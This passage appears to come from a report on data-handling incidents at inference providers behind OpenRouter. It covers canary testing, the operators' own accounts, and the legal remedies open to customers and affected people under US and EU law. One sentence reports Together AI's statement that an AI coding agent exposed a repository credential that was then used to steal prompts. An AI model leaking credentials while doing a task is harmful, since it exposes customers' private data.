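Dragos published its findings on 19 November. Three days later, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three operators, withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints and notified all potentially affected customers. Some of those endpoints belonged to operators that the researchers had flagged, and OpenRouter withdrew the label from others as a precaution. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

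OpenRouter is also adapting the canary method so it can keep testing operators. An endpoint has to pass validation before it can regain the label, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). In May, OpenRouter had listed retention policies as stated in each operator's own terms. Testing provides better evidence than those promises, although it can miss data that an operator stores quietly.

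Press reports disagree about which operators OpenRouter removed, and the names remain unconfirmed. The Spanish-language technology site ENTER.CO and the Chinese site IT之家 both name Together AI, Phala and Novita. But OpenRouter announced the removals without naming anyone, and had still not named the three operators on 1 December. It separately listed the security announcements it had received from operators. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that Together AI, Phala and Novita had posted disclosures, but that nothing linked these to the removals. Some reporters may have assumed that the three companies with disclosures were the three removed, but a company can disclose an incident without being removed.

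### What the operators said

According to ENTER.CO, Together AI said an AI coding agent had exposed a credential for a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Someone used the credential to download stored samples of prompts from June and July. Whether Together AI broke a promise by storing those samples depends on the retention settings the customers had chosen.

Phala said an attacker had compromised a server that handled requests from OpenRouter for a DeepSeek model. The attacker had access on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November, and took application credentials from the affected virtual machines.

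From 28 May to 11 November, Novita sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service. Novita blamed a routing error. Customers would have had trouble noticing from the answers that their prompts were going to a company they had not chosen, because MiniMax presumably ran the model they had asked for. A test of the model's identity could have passed throughout for the same reason.

The three companies blame an accident, an attack and a misconfiguration, and none admits to deceiving anyone. These are the companies' own accounts, but customers can compare the dates and model names in them with their own records.

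Phala's case is relevant to the earlier question of whether hardware can protect data, because the company sells TEE hosting. The accounts from ENTER.CO and IT之家 leave open whether the compromised machines were attested, so the incident is not evidence for or against attestation. If they were attested, the attacker may have exploited a flaw in the measured software, and if they were not, the customers never had the protection of attestation. Anyone who buys from a company that offers both attested and unattested hosting should ask which one will handle their requests.

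A fourth company, Atlas Cloud, voluntarily withdrew its models from OpenRouter while it completed security tests. Atlas Cloud was itself a customer of MiniMax, whose data centres in Singapore it had chosen to keep its customers' data out of China. The Standard reports that after the findings, Atlas Cloud stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and warned customers to treat any secrets in those requests as exposed.

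### What removal can do

A router can act faster than a court, and it doesn't have to establish whether an operator lied or was careless. It can also remove an operator that serves open-weight models without much disruption to the router's customers, because another company can usually run the same weights.

An operator that OpenRouter excludes may lose a lot of sales. *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと* (一色, 2026) calculates from OpenRouter's public rankings that the router handled about 115 trillion tokens in the first week of September 2026, about 23 times as many as a year earlier. An operator that received 1% of that traffic and charged an average of 20 cents per million tokens would lose $230,000 in sales for each week it was excluded. Its profit would fall by less, since it would also save the cost of producing those tokens.

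An operator has a reason to fix a fault if it can return afterwards. OpenRouter's validation rule works this way for the zero-retention label, which an operator can lose on one endpoint while still selling through others. A router that could only remove operators entirely might hesitate to punish a minor breach.

However, quick punishment does not make up for the time a breach goes undetected. The earliest breach Dragos found began in mid-July, four months before OpenRouter announced the removals.

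### What removal cannot do

None of the measures that OpenRouter had completed by 22 November compensates people whose details were in the prompts. OpenRouter notified its customers, who may not be the people at risk. If the county's contractor had used one of the breached operators, it would have received the notice, and the appellants would have learned of the breach only if the contractor told the county and the county told them. The companies advised customers to replace any passwords or keys in their prompts, but that would not help an appellant whose medical history was in a prompt.

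A removed operator can also come back under a new company name, or sell its capacity to a reseller that the router still lists. It can keep its direct customers and work with other routers, which don't know whom to avoid unless someone publishes the names. OpenRouter may have good reasons for not publishing them, such as fairness to a company that was the victim of a crime. Outsiders could compare old and new copies of its public directory, but a missing entry wouldn't show whether a company was removed or, like Atlas Cloud, withdrew voluntarily.

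Removing operators doesn't bind the marketplace itself either. OpenRouter investigated the operators, chose the penalties and decides who may return. OpenRouter's *Privacy Policy* allows it to change that policy at any time without prior notice. According to ConductAtlas' *Disclaimer of Responsibility for Third-Party AI Provider Data Handling*, the policy also disclaims responsibility for how operators handle what customers send through the service. A customer that wants more protection has to get it from a contract.

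### Terms for the county's contract

Cybernews quotes Moore's warning that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop", meaning the first company that receives the prompt. The county's contract has a similar weakness, because it binds the contractor but not the routers or operators the contractor uses. The county therefore has to require the contractor to get the same commitments from every other company that handles an appeal.

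| Subject | What the contract should require |
|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.8-27B at 16 bits, identified by the hash of its weights file, with agreed instructions, sampling settings and software |
| Companies | A list of every company that may handle an appeal, each bound by the same terms, with no automatic switch to others |
| Records | A full record of each run sent to the county with the answer, after which the contractor deletes its copy of the appeal |
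| Audits | Access for the state's laboratory to records and machines, unannounced visits, and permission to plant invented appeals |
| Changes | The county's consent before any planned change, and notice of a fault or breach within 48 hours, with a list of affected appeals |
| Refunds | Return of the fee for every appeal processed outside these terms, whatever the cause |
| Fixed damages | An agreed sum for each affected appeal |

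The rule against automatic switching means the service stops whenever the named operator fails. That would be a serious problem for a live chat service, but a housing appeal can wait a few hours.

Auditors need complete records to rerun an answer, but a thief can steal whatever records a company keeps, as Together AI's case showed. The county can largely avoid this conflict by holding the full records itself for as long as an appellant can challenge the decision. The contractor would keep only hashes and its deployment logs, which show what software ran and when but contain no appeals.

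The county can use Dragos's method too, because it has the right to plant invented appeals. The state auditor already has a reason to create such appeals, to test its laboratories, and it could put a different private web address in each one. If someone opened an address, the auditor would know which appeal had leaked and could check which companies had handled it. The contract should forbid those companies from opening links in appeals, so that none can later blame a visit on its security software.

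Requiring notice helps only if the county can use the information. The county can't tell which appellants to contact if the contractor announces only that "some requests" went to the wrong company. When the contractor can't identify the affected appeals, the contract should treat every appeal since the last clean audit as affected, which gives the contractor a reason to keep good logs. The contractor should be able to make urgent security repairs without prior consent if it gives notice the same day, so that it doesn't have to leave a known hole open while it waits for a county official.

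#### Setting the damages

With fixed damages, the county doesn't have to prove its exact loss for each appeal. But American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is far out of proportion to the loss the parties could have expected. If the auditor checks only 1% of answers, the penalty needed to offset the contractor's $20 bonus is about $2,200. A new review costs only $200, so a court might well reject that penalty.

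The county can solve this by having the auditor check more answers. If the auditor checks 10% of them with the same test, a payment of about $202 per detected alteration is enough. The county could then set damages at $250 per affected appeal, to cover the review and related staff time. A court is much more likely to accept that sum, and 100 reruns a month cost only a few dollars. The county should also abolish the $20 bonus, which would remove the gain that the penalty has to offset. These damages would still not deter a contractor that secretly received more from someone else, such as a landlords' association.

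The remedy also has to fit the promise the contractor broke. Suppose the contractor's operator repeats Novita's mistake for five and a half months, at 1,000 appeals a month. If the company that received the appeals ran the right model with the right settings, the county can leave its decisions in place, but it has to tell up to 5,500 people where their files went. If the operator used the wrong model for all 5,500 appeals, the county would also owe new reviews. Assuming 700 skipped reviews a month, as before, these would cost $770,000.

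Suppliers commonly cap their liability at the fees a customer has paid over some period, which could leave the county to pay most of the cost of new reviews. The county should insist that the cap not apply to that cost, and ask for insurance or a larger deposit in case the contractor cannot pay.

A small customer with an ordinary online account has little chance of negotiating such terms. The county has more leverage because it is hiring a contractor for a continuing service, and the contractor can choose its suppliers. Moore recommends running a model on one's own machines where possible, and otherwise dealing directly with a major provider. Qwen3.8-27B fits on a single H100, so the contractor could run it without a router or outside operator. Fewer companies would then see the appeals, but the county would depend more on the contractor's honesty and security and still need the audits.

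The contract can also give appellants rights, such as a copy of the record in their case and, if an audit finds a fault, a new review at the contractor's expense. Without such terms, appellants will usually have no claim under the contract, because it is between the county and the contractor.

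## What the law offers customers and people affected

An operator that lies about its model may break the law even if its customer never negotiated good terms. A consumer who pays for a chatbot can use consumer protection laws, and a public body can use laws against defrauding the government. The appellant bought nothing, so they must rely mainly on laws about how authorities and companies treat people.

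### Customers who did not get the model they paid for

In the United States, a customer who sues for breach of contract has to prove that the operator made a promise and broke it, and that the customer lost something as a result. The operator's motive is irrelevant, so an accidental fault can be a breach, just as a secret substitution can. A court usually awards the difference in value between the promised service and the delivered one, plus other losses that both sides could have foreseen when they signed.

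The operator usually holds the evidence. A customer can get it through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, unless the judge dismisses the case first. With an open-weight model, the customer can compare the operator's answers with those of a reference copy before suing, which makes an early dismissal less likely.

It may be harder to show what the operator promised. A model's name on a price list does not specify its precision or sampling settings. Companies also state aims without guaranteeing them. For example, Anthropic wrote in its 2025 postmortem that it aimed to give users equally good responses on every platform that serves Claude. A court could well treat such a statement as an aim rather than a contract term.

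A customer can also sue for misrepresentation if a false statement persuaded it to buy. To prove fraud, the customer must show that the operator knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Negligent misrepresentation requires only that the operator had no reasonable grounds for believing the statement. Suppose the contractor buys its answers from a host that secretly runs a smaller model. If the contractor believed the host, it did not commit fraud, but it may have been negligent if it repeated the host's label for the model to the county for a year without ever testing the service.

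The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC has to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choice, but it does not have to prove intent. It can demand a company's documents before it sues. Customers cannot sue under Section 5 themselves, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the FTC to recover their money.

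In 2025 the FTC accused Workado, which sold a detector for AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53%. The resulting order required Workado to stop making claims without evidence and to notify customers, but not to refund them. An operator that advertises full precision while running 4-bit weights could face a similar order.

European consumers have an easier task. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims and entitles consumers harmed by them to remedies such as compensation or a lower price. Under the Digital Content Directive, a trader that supplies a service continuously must prove that the service matched the contract while it ran. An operator without records could therefore lose to a European consumer even if an American customer could not prove the same case. Both directives protect only people who buy for private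 purposes, so neither the contractor nor the county could use them.

### What the lawsuits over Claude test

Customers have sued Anthropic over the quality of its Claude service and how much use its subscriptions allow. Claude is Anthropic's own closed model, so the customers have no reference copy to run. The suits concern settings, faults and usage limits, not a different model served under Claude's name.

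The suit over quality is *In re Claude Service Degradation Litigation*, a proposed class action in a federal court in California. According to Panin (2026), in *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control*, the plaintiffs allege that Anthropic wrongfully degraded its paid plans between 4 March and 6 May 2026. Panin has a commercial interest in the subject, since he runs an AI computing company and argues that businesses should run open-weight models themselves.

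A complaint by a subscriber, Isabelo Pascual, covers the same dates in the same court and appears to be part of that case. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026), Pascual alleges that from 26 March customers used up their five-hour allowances faster at busy times on weekdays. Pascual also alleges that faults Anthropic acknowledged made Claude Code, its programming tool, reason less well, lose context and repeat tasks, which also used up allowances. Anthropic later reset the limits, and on 6 May it raised them and dropped the peak-hour rule. Pascual objects that nobody got a refund for the earlier weeks.

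Panin lists three causes that Anthropic identified in April. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, a bug had discarded earlier reasoning after a session sat idle, and a new instruction to be brief had made the code worse. He describes all three as intentional, which does not fit the bug.

Anthropic acknowledged the change in reasoning effort but denied that it was connected to a shortage of computing power, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). The company pointed to a 6 March post on X in which the head of Claude Code told users how to choose a different level. In a contract claim, the reason for the change would matter less than whether Anthropic had promised high effort and whether the post was adequate notice. The reason would matter much more in a fraud claim.

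The subscribers would also have to show what the lost quality was worth. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", but that is an opinion, not a measurement. The best measurements are probably in Anthropic's own records. Two months of service cost $40 on the cheapest paid plan and $400 on the most expensive. If a court found the service was worth a quarter less than its price, those subscribers would recover $10 and $100 respectively. Few people would sue individually for such small amounts, so a class action matters here.

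As of mid-November 2026, Anthropic was still defending the case. A ruling in the separate suit over usage limits better shows what a judge requires at the start of a case. In that suit, Karl Kahn and Solomon Smith object to Anthropic's claim that its Max plans give "5x or 20x more usage" than its Pro plan. The Max plans do give that much more in each five-hour session, but the plaintiffs calculate that the weekly limits for one Claude model were only 3.5 and 6 times as high as Pro's.

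On 6 November 2026, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main consumer claim proceed in a lawsuit over Anthropic's marketing of Claude subscriptions (*ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*). He found it plausible that a significant portion of the targeted consumers, acting reasonably, could be misled. Anthropic had argued that its website disclosed the weekly limits, but Tse considered those disclosures too far removed from the main sales pages to justify dismissal, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*. The claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract can also proceed. Tse dismissed others, including one for unfair competition, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.

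Judges must assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so Tse did not find that Anthropic had misled anyone. On the contract question, Anthropic still maintains that it "never promised" fixed usage rates, an argument Berg (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*.

A host of open-weight models could face the same objection if it advertises a model by name on its sales page and mentions 4-bit weights only deep in its documentation. But Tse also found that Kahn had not given enough detail to show that he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes, as California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act requires. Many customers of model hosts are businesses, so they would have to rely on contract and misrepresentation claims instead.

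It would also be harder to prove that a host had swapped the model. Engadget's *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms* (2026) quotes one of the plaintiffs' lawyers complaining that consumers "don't know what's in the black box", but subscribers can at least watch their allowance run down. A customer who suspects a swap needs a statistical test just to find out whether there is anything to complain about.

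### Public purchasers

The US False Claims Act lets the federal government recover money from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. An invoice for screening appeals with Qwen3.8-27B could be such a claim if the contractor ran something else. The Act applies to the county's contract only if federal money pays for at least part of the programme. California and some other states have similar laws that also protect local governments' money.

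The government has to prove that the contractor knew the claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out or recklessly ignored the risk, so an honest mistake is not enough. The false statement also has to be material, meaning it mattered to the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court treated continued payment by a government that knows of a breach as strong evidence that the breach was not material. If county officials learn that the contractor has quantized the model and keep paying its invoices, they weaken any later case.

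The Act also helps with evidence, because an employee who has seen the deployment logs can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. The contractor has to pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of at least about $14,000 for each false claim. A contractor that sent six monthly invoices of $30,000 each for a service a court considered worthless would owe $540,000 in damages and at least about $84,000 in penalties.

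Prosecutors already use the Act against companies that misdescribe their computer systems. In 2025 the defence company Raytheon and related firms paid $8.4 million to settle allegations that they had not met cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. The settlement did not determine whether the allegations were true.

Public bodies can also stop buying from a dishonest contractor. Federal agencies can bar a contractor from new contracts across the government, usually for up to three years, and counties have their own rules. Courts may give public bodies considerable latitude where security is at stake. Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* that a federal appeals court upheld a decision in September to treat Claude as a "supply chain risk". That dispute did not involve a cheating host, and a related case was ongoing in October.

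### The developer whose name is on the model

A developer can sue for trademark infringement if a host's use of the model's name is likely to confuse customers about what they are buying. The developer can gather the first evidence as any customer could, by querying the host and comparing the answers with those from its own copy of the model. If the developer wins, a court can order the host to stop the infringement and hand over the profits from it.

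An honest host may use a model's name to say what it runs. Quantized copies are less straightforward, but *Champion Spark Plug v. Sanders* (1947) is a useful precedent. The Supreme Court let dealers sell reconditioned spark plugs under the original maker's name as long as they clearly marked them as repaired or used. By analogy, a host could probably sell a 4-bit copy under the name Qwen if it clearly labelled the copy as 4-bit.

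Licences are less useful against substitution. Qwen released its Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which requires anyone who passes on altered files to state that they changed them. That duty probably does not apply to a host that returns only text, because it passes on no files. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also covers services that contain the model and requires them to display "Built with Llama". But a host that runs an entirely different model has not used the licensed weights, so the developer can rely only on its trademark.

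It is uncertain whether any developer has brought such a case against a host. The Claude suits differ because customers brought them against the developer. When Moonshot found large differences between hosts of its Kimi models, it published scores and offered technical help. A developer may prefer this to suing because hosts bring its model to more users.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

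European law would not normally protect appellants in an American county, so suppose a city in the EU hires the same contractor for the same work. The EU AI Act gives most duties to the provider, which develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system, has lighter duties. Here the contractor is the provider and the city is the deployer.

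Under the Act, a system is high-risk if it helps public authorities assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. The Act exempts some preparatory work, so the contractor might argue that its tool only prepares files for an officer. However, the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and a score based on someone's income and medical history may well count as profiling.

A provider of a high-risk system has to manage the system's risks, document how it works, make it accurate enough for its purpose and build in automatic logging. The city has to assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It also has to tell appellants that it uses the system, which many of them would not otherwise know.

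An appellant harmed by a significant decision based on the system's output can demand an explanation from the city. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover the seed or the hash of the weights, so the appellant could get a clear explanation and still not know whether the contractor had swapped the model.

The appellant can also complain to a national regulator, which can demand the contractor's documents and logs. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher if the company is large. The Act itself gives the appellant no right to compensation.

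None of this helps an appellant yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for this kind of high-risk system to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on the same classification, so an appellant probably cannot rely on it before then either. Under the Act's transitional rules, a system that a public authority already uses on that date may have until August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly.

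#### When altering a model makes an operator a provider

The Act also places duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained them. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines explain when someone who alters such a model becomes the provider of the altered version. The test compares the computation used for the alteration, $C_{mod}$, with the computation used to train the original, $C_{orig}$. The operator becomes a provider if

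$$C_{mod} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{orig}.$$

Quantization involves little or no training, so it falls far below this threshold, as does most retraining. If the contractor retrained Qwen3.8-27B once on 5,000 old appeals of 5,300 tokens each, it would use about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. For an ordinary model whose original training computation the operator cannot know or estimate, the threshold in the guidelines is a third of 10²³ operations, nearly 8,000 times as much as the contractor would need.

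The threshold therefore measures the amount of work that went into an alteration, not its effect. The contractor could train the model to mark down tenants with rent arrears without becoming a provider of the model.

The contractor would still be the provider of the screening system because it sells the system under its own name, even if it never changes the model's weights. If the contractor relies on an outside host and the host secretly swaps the model, the host may have made what the Act calls a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. The host would then become the system's provider and take on the provider's duties, but a regulator would have to discover the swap before enforcing those duties.

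### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, lets an appellant ask the city for a copy of their personal data. The copy should include the recorded input, the summary and the score if the city or contractor still has them. The city normally has a month to reply.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, although national law can permit them with safeguards. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. A court could apply the same reasoning to the city, even if the city argues that an officer makes the decision, if officers almost never order a full review for an appeal with a low score. The city's own figures would show how often officers departed from the score.

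In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An explanation of how Qwen3.8-27B handled the appeal would be false if the contractor had secretly run another model. A company that says the explanation would reveal trade secrets may have to show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

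The city must also be able to show that it handled the data lawfully. The contractor needs the city's permission to pass appeals to another company, so an error like Novita's, which sent some prompts to MiniMax, could break the law even if the right model answered. The appellant can claim compensation for financial loss or distress, but must prove the harm and its connection to the breach.

### The new Product Liability Directive

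The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that people reach over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. The contractor would count as the manufacturer of its screening tool. A developer that gives away weights outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds those weights into a paid product is not.

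The directive also makes evidence easier to get. Once the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows the defect or link is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

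The appellant's difficulty is that the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination by itself or purely financial loss, such as a refused housing benefit. An appellant who lost their home and developed depression might have a claim, but would still have to persuade a court that a wrong score made the software unsafe.

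A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made ordinary negligence claims easier to prove, but the European Commission abandoned it in 2025. Such claims now depend on each country's law.

### The appellant's case with and without logs

In the American county, an appellant's best claim may be against the county. The US Constitution requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away benefits someone already receives. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court in Idaho ruled that the state had violated this requirement by using an unreliable formula to set budgets for disabled people's care. This claim is weaker for first-time applicants. An appellant could also request the county's file under the state's public-records law.

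The appellant could also sue the contractor for negligence, but would first have to establish that the contractor owed a duty to someone outside the contract. In an ordinary civil case, the appellant would then have to show that, more likely than not, the wrong model processed their appeal and changed the result. If the complaint is instead about a hidden instruction, the record and reruns of the appeal can provide good evidence of both the instruction and its effect.

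Suppose nobody kept logs, but the county saved the text of its appeals and answers. An auditor tests a batch and finds that about a tenth of the answers came from a cheaper model. This is strong evidence that the contractor cheated the county. But an appellant chosen at random can show only about a 10% chance that the cheaper model handled their appeal, and they have to show more than 50%. An appellant with rent arrears would have a stronger case if the auditor could show that the contractor used the cheaper model for most tenants in arrears. Even then, they would have to prove that the genuine model would have led to a different decision.

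| Route | What happens if no logs exist |
|---|---|
| Fair procedure (US) | The claim can survive, because the county may be unable to give adequate reasons for its decision |
| Negligence | The claim usually fails, because the appellant cannot connect the cheating to their own case |
| EU AI Act | From December 2027 the missing logs can themselves be a breach, but the appellant gets no compensation under the Act |
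| GDPR | The city may fail to show that it complied, but the appellant still has to prove harm |
| Product liability (EU) | A court cannot order disclosure of records that never existed, though it may presume a defect if the appellant shows that one is likely |

An appellant in the United States should ask the county and the contractor in writing to preserve their records as soon as a dispute seems likely. Under the federal rules, a court can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them. A contractor that never created any logs has usually destroyed nothing, so it can be better off than one that kept careful records. The county can prevent this by making complete records a condition of payment.

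Without logs, appellants are more likely to get their decisions reopened than to win damages. If a court finds the county's procedure unfair, it can order new reviews for everyone the procedure may have affected, without first establishing which model processed each file.
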